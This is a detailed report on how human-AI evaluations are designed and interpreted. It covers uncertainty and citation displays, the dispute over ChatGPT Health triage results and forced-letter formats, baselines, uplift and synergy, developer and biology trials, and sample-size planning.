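Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured decisions as well as opinions. They asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them prepared answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw uncertainty information for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for individual words. Everyone could look things up online.

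Showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step, or individual words did not reliably improve the accuracy of people's final answers. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, and marking uncertain steps made them do less checking themselves. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers, but did not make them agree with the model more. Extra detail about uncertainty can apparently reassure people instead of prompting them to check.

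*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tested how citations affect trust, using a website where people could ask anything and get a reply with zero, one or five citations. Users trusted replies with citations more, even when the citations had been picked at random from earlier questions. People who checked the citations reported less trust, although this may be partly because people who already had doubts were more likely to check.

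The best evidence that an interface feature can improve decisions also concerns sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources tended to make people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. People were most accurate with both an explanation and sources when the model was right, but with sources and no explanation when it was wrong. A designer choosing between the two would therefore need to know how often the model answers users' questions incorrectly.

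## Can the test format create or hide failures?

An evaluator's rules for answers can change a score even when the model and the question stay the same. The most common rule is a forced choice, where the model must pick one of a few listed answers. This shows the model the possible answers and rules out every other reply.

Showing a model the answer options can hide a failure. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions, first with the options and then without them. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of this drop may come from the marking, because a question written for four options can have several reasonable answers without them, and the judge looked only for the one in the key. But every model lost at least about 24 percentage points, which suggests that the models often recognised answers they would not have produced.

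A test can create a failure by restricting how a model may reply. In ChatBench, models saw the answer options whether or not they had to reply with only a letter, but they usually did better when they could write more. Both effects matter in a dispute over ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

### The 51.6% figure

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added test results and examination findings. The researchers ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race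 and gender. Some variants also added a comment from family or friends playing down the symptoms, or an obstacle to getting care. Team members entered all 960 prompts on the ChatGPT website between 9 and 11 January, each in a new conversation.

Each prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence score and one of four letters:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: make a doctor's appointment within weeks
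- C: get seen by a doctor in one to two days
- D: leave for the emergency room immediately

The prompt also told the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three doctors used clinical guidelines to decide which letters were correct. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

Only four vignettes had D as the single correct answer, so the headline figure comes from 64 responses, 33 of which were C. Two of the four describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma responses (88%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses (16%), so the headline figure depends heavily on which conditions were tested. The 16 variants of each vignette show whether race or a friend's reassurance changes the advice, but they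 add little evidence about emergencies in general.

After a referee pointed out how few of the vignettes were emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. It chose D in all 128 responses. Including these responses would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. They suggest that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but misses those that depend on how an illness is likely to develop. This fits the results, but the evidence that it misses the second kind comes from only two illnesses.

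An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argued that it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt.

### A first reply with 17 new scenarios

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested this objection in two studies, reported in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). For the first, language models generated 17 scenarios under a doctor's direction. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then answered the same patient-style messages with and without restrictions like those in the original study. They chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time with the restrictions and 70.1% without them, a difference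 of 6.4 points before rounding.

The largest effect came from one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care, GPT-5.2 recommended it in 16% of runs, and Gemini 3 Flash in 24%. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. In a smaller test, forbidding clarifying questions or telling the models to use only the information in the message made little difference, so the letter requirement seems to have been the restriction that mattered.

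The failure appeared when the models had to answer with a letter and the description of the asthma attack was more detailed. When the researchers described the attack in a short patient message without measurements, all five models chose the emergency letter in every run, despite the restrictions, so the forced letter did not cause the failure by itself.

### The original vignettes in four formats

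In their second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 original vignettes to six models through APIs. They also rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it, keeping all the facts, and a clinician checked the rewrites. They tested both wordings with each of two kinds of answer. The table shows how often the models chose an acceptable level of care, and how often they under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

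| Wording and answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a forced letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, forced letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, patient wording with a free-text answer scored 3.1 points below the original prompt, while the same wording scored highest when the answer had to be a letter. The statistical tests treat responses to the same 60 vignettes as independent, so these small differences are less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

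The emergency results vary much more. With patient wording, under-triage rose from about 21% when the models chose a letter to 50% when they answered in free text, which is close to the original headline figure. Most of the increase came from two vignettes, one describing ketoacidosis by symptoms alone and the other describing asthma with measurements. When required to choose a letter, the models chose D in all 24 responses to these two vignettes. On the symptoms-only asthma vignette, they failed to choose D in most responses, whatever the format.

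### Turning a written answer into a letter

To score free text on the original scale, the researchers had two language models read each reply and assign a letter. They instructed these judges to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if the situation changed. The judges gave different letters to 11.5% of replies overall, but did so much more often on some emergencies. For the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette in its original wording, one judge scored only one of the six replies as a recommendation to go to the emergency room, while the other scored five that way.

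The replies to this vignette in patient wording show why. They typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check them. The scale has no letter for "today", which is sooner than C but less urgent than D. Every emergency reply in patient wording that the judges marked as under-triage received a C.

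Such advice is also hard to score because its outcome depends on what the patient does next. In the version of this vignette with test results, the patient's glucose is 320, more than three times the upper limit of normal. A patient who followed the advice would therefore go to the emergency room, either after finding a high reading or because they had no meter. But a patient who stopped reading at "be seen today" might call a clinic and wait. A test with one message and one reply can't show which of these would happen.

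Using keyword searches, the researchers estimated that 60% of the 720 free-text replies to patient wording made more urgent care conditional on details the patient hadn't given, and that 37% asked the patient a direct question. Requiring the model to answer with a letter removes this ambiguity by making it guess the missing information.

An evaluator could add a fifth label for replies that leave the decision open. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tried this with three small open models in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*. For one model, both judges gave the label to four of 60 replies, including one that recommended different levels of care for different blood-pressure readings. A clinician considered three of the four appropriate. The label applied much less often than the keyword count suggested, partly because it excluded replies that added conditions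 to a main recommendation.

### What the clinician audit found

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues also had a clinician review 24 replies in a blinded audit, choosing many that were hard to score. The clinician reviewed 15 contested replies again and, for each one, agreed with at least one of the judges about what it recommended. But the clinician's own view of how urgently the patient needed care fell within the benchmark's accepted range in fewer than half of these cases.

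The clinician rated 20 of the 23 audited replies as safe. The audit included one reply to each of the two symptoms-only emergency vignettes, and the clinician considered C appropriate and safe for both, so the main disagreement was with the answer key.

This doesn't show that the key is wrong. Three doctors had independently agreed on it, guided by clinical standards, while the audit relied on one clinician and a small sample chosen for difficulty. The key is especially uncertain for the symptoms-only asthma vignette, which keeps the fuller version's D label but omits the measurements that help to justify it, such as a raised carbon dioxide level. Yet a clinician who reviewed a different model's reply to the same vignette for Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues objected that the reply should have made a definite urgent recommendation.

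### Why the two replies point in different directions

In the most direct comparison, which kept the patient's message the same and changed only the rules for the answer, free-text answers did 6.4 points better with the 17 new scenarios and 5.7 points worse with the 60 original vignettes.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues offer three explanations. The new scenarios contained different information, and some versions deliberately left out measurements. The first study also removed several restrictions at once, whereas the second changed the format in smaller steps. Judges also had to reduce each written reply to a single letter, which could make good advice look wrong.

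The third explanation accounts for the poor free-text results in the second study but not for the reversal, because judges also scored free text in the first study, where it did better. Differences in the cases are a more likely cause. With only 17 scenarios, each is worth about 6 points, so a complete reversal on one scenario could produce most of the gap.

Whether free text raises or lowers accuracy also depends on the model. In the study of small open models, which used the original vignettes in patient wording, free text raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 4B by 17 points but lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10. The smaller model did worse in the forced-choice format partly because of the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level of care, its forced-choice accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, about the same as in free text.

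In the same study, a simple classifier could identify emergencies almost perfectly from the models' internal activity while they were reading a case. It did worse when the models were about to answer, although the decline was clear in only two of the three. Information about urgency may therefore become less accessible before the answer. But the decline was similar in both formats, so it can't explain why one format scored better than the other.

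Fraile Navarro and colleagues revised their claim after the second study. An earlier version of their paper was titled *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. In the October 2026 version, they write "not only model capability" and no longer claim that natural conversation generally restores performance.

### What the original study can still support

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have published a response to the replication, but they had answered similar objections from a referee before their own paper came out. They had used only one prompt template. They required letter answers so that they could score responses consistently and with less subjective interpretation, and they acknowledged that open-ended advice might be more hedged.

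They also argued that, because their vignettes were complete and clearly organised, "performance with incomplete consumer inputs is unlikely to be superior." The Oxford trial partly supports this argument, since people there often left out important facts. But their own emergency results do not clearly fit it. ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 16 responses when the prompt included test results and in none when it didn't. Extra information can apparently make a model's triage less urgent as well as more urgent, so a complete, clearly organised vignette is not necessarily the easiest test.

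The replication can't show that ChatGPT Health was safe. It used different models through APIs, without the product's own settings. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, while the replication used larger models such as Claude Opus 4.6. The four-format comparison also used only the basic variant of each vignette, with no obstacle to care and no friend playing down the symptoms. In that variant, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of only four emergencies, so the replication's 16.7% should be compared with 25% rather than 51.6%.

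The omitted variants may matter. In a separate test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave two models all 16 variants of each of the two symptoms-only emergencies, using the original prompt. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 16 of 32. On the ketoacidosis vignette, Opus recommended it in all eight responses without the friend's reassurance but in one of eight with it. Both models had to follow the same answer rules, so format alone can't explain the difference between them.

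Another finding of the original study doesn't depend on letters. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line, but the banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no test results and in none when the prompt included normal results. A replication through an API can't test the banner, because it is part of the product.

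OpenAI has since changed the product, rolling out a dedicated space called Health in ChatGPT in July 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). The results from either side may not apply to this new version.

Neither side studied patients, so the 51.6% doesn't measure how many people with an emergency would have stayed at home, and a clinician's judgment that a reply is safe doesn't show what someone would do after reading it. As a next step, Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose longer tests in which the evaluator writes the patient's answers in advance. The model could then ask for a glucose reading, receive it and revise its advice before anyone assigns a letter. Such a test would score conditional advice more fairly, but it would still assume that the patient takes the reading and reports it.

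## What should people using a chatbot be compared with?

A study that follows patients through to their decisions still needs something to compare those decisions with. Researchers have used several baselines, and the choice of baseline can change their conclusions about a chatbot.

### Four baselines for one chatbot

In the invented warfarin study, chatbot users scored 70%, people on their own 60% and the model alone 95%. Suppose the researchers add two more groups of similar people, one using a search engine and the leaflet in the packet, and the other phoning a pharmacist.

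| Baseline | Suitable choices | Chatbot users, by comparison | What the comparison is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 60% | 10 points better | Finding out whether the chatbot is better than nothing |
| People with their usual sources | 70% | No different | Deciding whether people should switch to the chatbot |
| People who phone a pharmacist | 90% | 20 points worse | Deciding whether the chatbot can replace an expert |
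| Model alone, given all the facts | 95% | 25 points worse | Measuring what gets lost between model and user |

The same chatbot looks helpful when its users are compared with the first group, useless with the second and harmful with the third. *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) argues that no baseline is correct for every purpose. But for measuring how chatbots affect people's lives, the right baseline is what those people would have done without them.

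Without the chatbot, people would usually have made their decisions in a mixture of ways. If 50 of the 100 chatbot users would have decided alone, 40 would have searched and 10 would have phoned a pharmacist, about 67 would have chosen well, so the chatbot adds three good choices. If 30 would have decided alone, 50 would have searched and 20 would have phoned, 71 would have chosen well, so the chatbot does slight harm. Researchers rarely know the real mixture, and it can change as more people adopt chatbots.

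Results in real studies also depend on the baseline. In two experiments that Tappin describes, people who used ChatGPT to research crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who did no research, but no more accurate than people who searched the internet. In another trial, a therapy chatbot improved symptoms compared with being on a waiting list, but critics objected that waiting for treatment may itself make people worse. The Oxford trial used people's usual sources as its baseline, which is harder to beat than no help.

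Another problem with comparing chatbot users to experts is that the two groups often work under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using language models outscored experts on three of the four biology benchmarks that had expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models, so the result doesn't show that the novices would match experts who also had a chatbot.

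### Uplift and synergy

Let H be the score of people without the chatbot, M the score of the model alone and J the joint score. Two differences summarise the comparison:

uplift = J − H

synergy = J − max(H, M).

Uplift is positive when people do better with the chatbot than without it. Synergy is positive only when they also do better than the model alone. In the warfarin example, uplift over people with no help is 10 points and synergy is −25 points. Both figures depend on what H includes. If the people without the chatbot may use their usual sources, uplift is zero.

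Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone measured both quantities in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine different kinds of score, they expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

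On average, people did better with AI than alone, with an uplift of 0.64, conventionally a medium to large effect. But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, with a synergy of −0.23 (margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. Where people did better than the AI on their own, synergy averaged 0.46, and where the AI did better, it averaged −0.54. One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same design for different tasks, with AI that was 73% accurate in both of these cases:

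| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so this ability mattered a great deal.

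Few of these systems resembled chatbots. Most used older kinds of AI, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. For tasks that involved creating something, synergy averaged 0.19, but the true value could be zero or slightly negative.

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that updates automatically as new work appears, using AI agents to find studies, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Average uplift was 0.53 and average synergy was −0.35. The margins of error for synergy in the two reviews overlap, so we can't conclude that the losses have grown.

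Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so most of this research can show uplift but not whether the person improved on the model. Both uplift and synergy were greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies also differed in other ways that could explain this pattern. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage by hand.

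### Skill alone and skill with AI

An average uplift can hide large differences between people. Riedl and Weidmann used the ChatBench data to estimate two abilities for each participant, one for answering questions alone and one for answering them with a chatbot. The probability that person i answers question j correctly is

alone: P = σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

with AI: P = σ(κᵢ − βⱼ − γⱼ).

Here θ is the person's ability without AI, κ is their ability with AI, β is how hard the question is for people without AI, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when a chatbot is available. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. For example, someone with θ = 0 has a 27% chance of answering a question with β = 1. With the chatbot, the chance rises to 62% if κ = 1.5 and γ = 0.

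Participants answered different questions, so the equations distinguish low ability from the bad luck of getting harder questions. In the main data, each person answered only three questions alone, which is too few to rank individuals. The method therefore pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and the conclusions are about the whole group.

After these adjustments, uplift was 16 percentage points with Llama and 24 with GPT-4o, and the margins of error overlapped. The statistical model predicted held-out answers clearly better with two abilities than with one. The variance in ability between people was 59% lower when they had a chatbot, because weaker participants gained most. This is partly a ceiling effect, since someone who already answers nearly everything correctly can't gain much on a multiple-choice test.

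The moderate correlation of 0.34 between people's ability when working alone and their ability with AI may understate how closely the two are related. Among participants who answered six questions alone, which measures solo ability more precisely, the correlation was 0.64. Even at the top of that estimate's margin of error, solo ability leaves 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained.

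Riedl and Weidmann also looked for what makes someone good at working with a chatbot. They used language models to rate how much each user's prompts took account of the chatbot's knowledge and abilities. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but not reliably better alone. A well-written prompt could earn a high rating even if the user hadn't considered the chatbot's knowledge or abilities, so the finding doesn't establish that considering them caused the better results.

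Their "synergy" of 16 to 24 points is the gain over people working alone, which this report calls uplift. Whether there was synergy in the stricter sense depends on how the model was tested. People using GPT-4o beat the model's letter-only score but not its free-text score. People using Llama scored about 72%, compared with 64% for the model in free text and 56% for people alone. The evidence for synergy is therefore much stronger for Llama, the weaker model.

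For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 1,621 people in experiments where participants received an AI's advice and explanations but could not talk to it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. They take this as a sign that conversation helps people do more than copy its answers. But the experiments also used different questions and a different kind of AI, so conversation may not be the only reason for the difference.

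### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known trial that measured both uplift and synergy is now mainly of historical interest, because it used GPT-4 in late 2023. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work with or without ChatGPT Plus. Both groups could use their normal medical references and search engines, and had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. Other doctors graded their reasoning without knowing who had used the chatbot.

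The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated uplift was 2 points, with a margin of error from −4 to 8. In three runs on the same cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. The trial also didn't test why the doctors failed to match the model. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. A related trial with 92 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, used open-ended questions about how to manage a patient's care. There, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only their usual resources, so the lack of uplift in diagnosis doesn't apply to all medical reasoning.

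### Software developers and a vanishing baseline

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured a different outcome, the time that real work takes. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), they recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

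Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed the reduction had been 20%. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it measured uplift (negative in this case) but not synergy.

METR began a second study in August 2025, when developers were increasingly using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out longer programming tasks on their own. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks but does not name any model. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first study and 4% less for new recruits. Both differences are within the margin of error of no change.

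By then, the baseline of work without AI had become harder to measure. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The study therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

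METR considers the results only weak evidence about the size of the effect, and thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than the results suggest. Lower pay than in the first study may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who now use AI all the time would not normally work without it, so a company choosing a new tool for them would learn more by comparing it with the tool they already have.

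### Novices in a biology laboratory

The third trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone, which was the baseline, or the internet and language models. The language models included ones from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 series, as well as GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 near the end of the trial.

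After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with models had completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). So few people finished that the size of any effect is unclear. The models could have cut the completion rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. Over time, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that they had helped.

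In a study by Zhang and colleagues, several of the same models helped make novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biology questions, compared with the same baseline. How much a model helps people answer questions is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps them do practical work.

The laboratory trial also shows when synergy is not a useful measure. A chatbot can't handle equipment, so M can't be measured, and the only available comparison is between people with the chatbot and people without it. The same is true of many everyday uses in which the user has to carry out the chatbot's advice.

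### Centaur evaluations

Some researchers want tests of people and AI together to become routine in AI evaluation. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such tests centaur evaluations, after the mythical half-human, half-horse creature. They argue that benchmarks direct research, so developers who compete only on tests that leave people out will build systems that replace people instead of helping them.

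A centaur evaluation has to specify who takes part, what interface they use and how the evaluator scores the result. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows a formula from economics to describe that result:

Y = fᵢ(K, L).

Performance with model i is Y = fᵢ(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. The model alone scores fᵢ(K, 0), the person alone scores fᵢ(0, L), and the two together score fᵢ(K, L). Evaluators can also report how much performance changes with each extra minute of human time.

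In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors spent about nine minutes on each case, so the three scores were roughly f(K, 0) = 92, f(0, 9) = 74 and f(K, 9) = 76. Adding nine minutes of a doctor's time to GPT-4 was associated with a score 16 points lower. The formula makes such a loss easy to see and lets an evaluator judge whether a small gain in quality is worth the extra time.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes a first test using real software problems. The test would compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI working at different times. People would also solve new problems unaided before and after the session, to see whether they had learned anything. A chatbot that raises people's scores while they use it could leave them less able to work without it, and none of the three trials above measured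 that.

Neither proposal would abolish model-only tests. Kulveit and colleagues would keep them for fast, cheap screening and reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems close to release. The case for centaur evaluations also rests partly on a view about what AI should be for. Someone happy for AI to replace people could reject that view and still want joint scores, because they measure how well a product works when people use it. The Stanford group was still preparing its own evaluations when it published the project page, so the proposal has not yet been shown to work in practice.

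### When the model does better alone

If GPT-4 diagnoses better than doctors who use GPT-4, a hospital might seem to have good reason to remove doctors from diagnosis. Vaccaro and colleagues note that most people expect a human-AI combination to beat either one alone, since otherwise they "would just use the best of the two". Nielsen (2025), a usability specialist, goes further, arguing that keeping a human in the loop "must die or be drastically reduced", especially for analytical tasks. On this view, centaur evaluations could lead people to keep a human step that makes results worse.

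The objection is strong when the model can do the whole task alone. The meta-analyses found losses on average, and Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest losses where the AI was stronger than the people. Merali's professionals also produced worse work than the best models did alone. A high uplift would hide this shortfall, which is a good reason to report the model-only score next to the joint score.

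But results for "the model alone" often depend on a lot of human work. In the study by Goh and colleagues, clinicians had already examined the patients and summarised their cases, and the researchers had refined the prompt through several drafts. The model's 92% therefore shows what GPT-4 could do with a complete case and a careful prompt. Goh and colleagues warn against reading it as support for diagnosis without a doctor's oversight, because the trial didn't test skills such as interviewing patients.

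In the warfarin example, the model-only score of 95% comes from questions that mention warfarin, but only 60 of the 100 users mentioned it. Suppose the chatbot recommended ibuprofen to the other 40 and everyone took exactly what it recommended. Only 57 people would then make a suitable choice, compared with 70 when users decided for themselves. In this case, letting users decide improves the result when the chatbot is scored on the information they actually gave it.

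A fair test of removing a human step would specify which step is being removed and give the model only the information it would have in practice, such as the user's own messages or a medical record. For example, a pharmacy could have software check a customer's prescriptions, so that nobody has to remember to mention warfarin, but still let the customer decide what to take. In some settings, a person must make the final decision for legal or safety reasons. Uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it, is then the more useful comparison because the model can't be used alone.

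## How is an evaluation with real users designed?

Besides choosing a baseline to compare chatbot users with, researchers have to decide who takes part, what participants do and what counts as a good result. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* organises these decisions into three stages: identifying the risk or harm, describing how people will use the model, and choosing what to measure. The framework is meant for safety studies, but the same stages suit studies of usefulness.

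Suppose a health service is thinking of offering a chatbot to people who take warfarin and wants to know whether it would help them choose a safe painkiller.

### Stating the question

"Is the chatbot safe?" is too vague to test, so the framework divides it into three more precise questions. Absolute risk is how often users choose an unsafe painkiller. Marginal risk is how much more or less often they make that choice than people without the chatbot. Residual risk is how often they still make it with a safeguard in place, such as a rule that the chatbot must ask about other medicines. Researchers can estimate absolute risk with one group of chatbot users. To estimate marginal risk, they also need a group without the chatbot, and to find out whether the safeguard helped, they need a group that uses the chatbot without it. They therefore have to choose their question before they recruit participants.

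Evaluators also have to decide whose outcomes count. The person harmed may be the user, such as a woman on warfarin who takes ibuprofen, or someone who never used the chatbot, such as a job applicant when a manager trusts its poor assessment of them. In deliberate misuse, the users who get what they want do the most damage, so a high joint score in a study of whether chatbots help novices with dangerous biology is a bad result.

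### Who takes part, and with what problem

Online panels can supply hundreds of participants within days, but their members are not typical chatbot users. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) accepted only US-based workers who had completed more than 100 earlier studies and had an approval rate of at least 98%. These workers probably read instructions more carefully than most people. Some recruits have software do the work for them, so the researchers hid a button on each task page that only an automated program would find. After these and other checks, they replaced ten participants.

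A panel may be good enough for a question about everyday shopping. The health service needs people who take warfarin, because they may already know the rule about ibuprofen, and many of them are older than the average online worker. Recruiting through clinics is slower, but the results then apply to the people who would use the chatbot. *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* reviews 21 earlier studies, few of which targeted a particular population or explained their choice of participants.

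Participants can bring their own problem or work on an assigned one. With an assigned scenario, as in the Oxford trial, everyone faces the same difficulty and the researchers know the right answer, but participants are only acting. People with their own problem care about the result, but their cases differ, and an expert has to work out afterwards what a good choice would have been. The health service could combine the two by asking patients what they would take for a headache today, given the medicines they actually take. A pharmacist who doesn't know which patients used the chatbot could then mark their choices.

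### What participants do

The framework distinguishes six forms of interaction. In assistance, the model supports a person who is doing the task. In direction, the person hands the task to the model. In collaboration, they work on it together, and in cooperation, each does a separate part. Exploration is conversation without a set goal. In exposure, the person only reads what the model has written.

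A study can test assistance, where patients choose a painkiller with a chatbot's help, or exposure, where they read a reply the researchers prepared. Exposure studies are cheaper and give every patient the same text, so they work well for comparing two layouts. But researchers can't use them to learn whether patients would forget to tell the chatbot they take warfarin, because the patients don't write prompts.

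When people type freely, researchers can see what users leave out. Guided prompting, such as a short lesson or a list of facts to include, shows what users could achieve with help. It is the right choice if the health service plans to give every patient the same guidance. Otherwise, it makes the chatbot look better than it will be in practice. Rules about effort have a similar effect. Morabito and colleagues told participants to spend at least five minutes on each task, but someone with a headache might send one message and leave.

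Pay also affects how hard participants try. With a flat fee, careless participants earn as much as careful ones. A bonus for each correct answer rewards accuracy, although it may make people more careful than they are at home. Morabito and colleagues offered $10 for the best submission on each task. With 162 people competing, the average participant could expect about six cents from each prize, so the prizes would mainly have motivated those who thought they could win.

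A single-session study costs little, loses few participants, and suits a question that a patient might ask once a year. It can't show whether people learn to mention their medicines, or whether they stop checking the chatbot's answers after it has been right ten times. These changes require repeated use, as do the social and emotional effects described below.

### How many people are enough

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the health service wants to be able to tell a chatbot with a joint score of 55% from a baseline of 45%. For two equal groups, the number of independent responses needed in each is about

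n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.55, n is about 390.

Two answers from the same person are not independent, since someone who does well on one task tends to do well on the next. If each person completes m tasks and the correlation between their results is ρ, the required number of responses grows by a factor of

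1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With two tasks each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.2, so each group needs about 470 responses from 235 people. Four tasks each would reduce the number of people to about 156, and eight would reduce it to about 117, but fatigue and practice may change how people behave by the time they have done eight tasks.

Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points instead of 10 requires about 1,570 independent responses per group, four times as many. Adding participants can't make up for having too few scenarios. The 51.6% figure for ChatGPT Health, for example, is based on four vignettes.

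Researchers often estimate the likely difference and correlation from a pilot. Morabito and colleagues' pilot had 18 people, one for each combination of conditions, and they acknowledge that estimates from so few people are noisy. It is safer to choose the smallest difference that would change the health service's decision, and to use the pilot mainly to find confusing instructions and broken software.

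### Fixing the plan, the record and the model

Before collecting data, researchers can preregister the study, which means publishing the main outcome, the sample size, the rules for excluding people and the analysis. A study like this produces dozens of possible results, and about one in 20 comparisons will look significant by chance if there are no real effects. Researchers can still explore the data after preregistering, but readers can tell which results were predicted. Exclusion rules matter particularly because researchers who remove fast respondents only after seeing the scores can raise or lower the joint score at will.

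The record of the conversation, which the framework calls an interaction trace, can include clicks, edits, pauses and device type as well as the messages. When a final score shows that 30 patients chose badly, the trace can show whether they left out warfarin or ignored a correct warning. But detailed logs also contain private information and may make people guarded about what they type, so researchers should collect only what they plan to analyse. Morabito and colleagues identified participants only by worker number and deleted the numbers after paying them.

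The model may change during a study, but researchers can often request a dated version through an API. Morabito and colleagues did this for all six of their models, including the GPT-5 release of 7 August 2025. Everyone assigned to a model then gets the same version, and other researchers can repeat the study until the company withdraws that version. However, participants don't use the consumer product.

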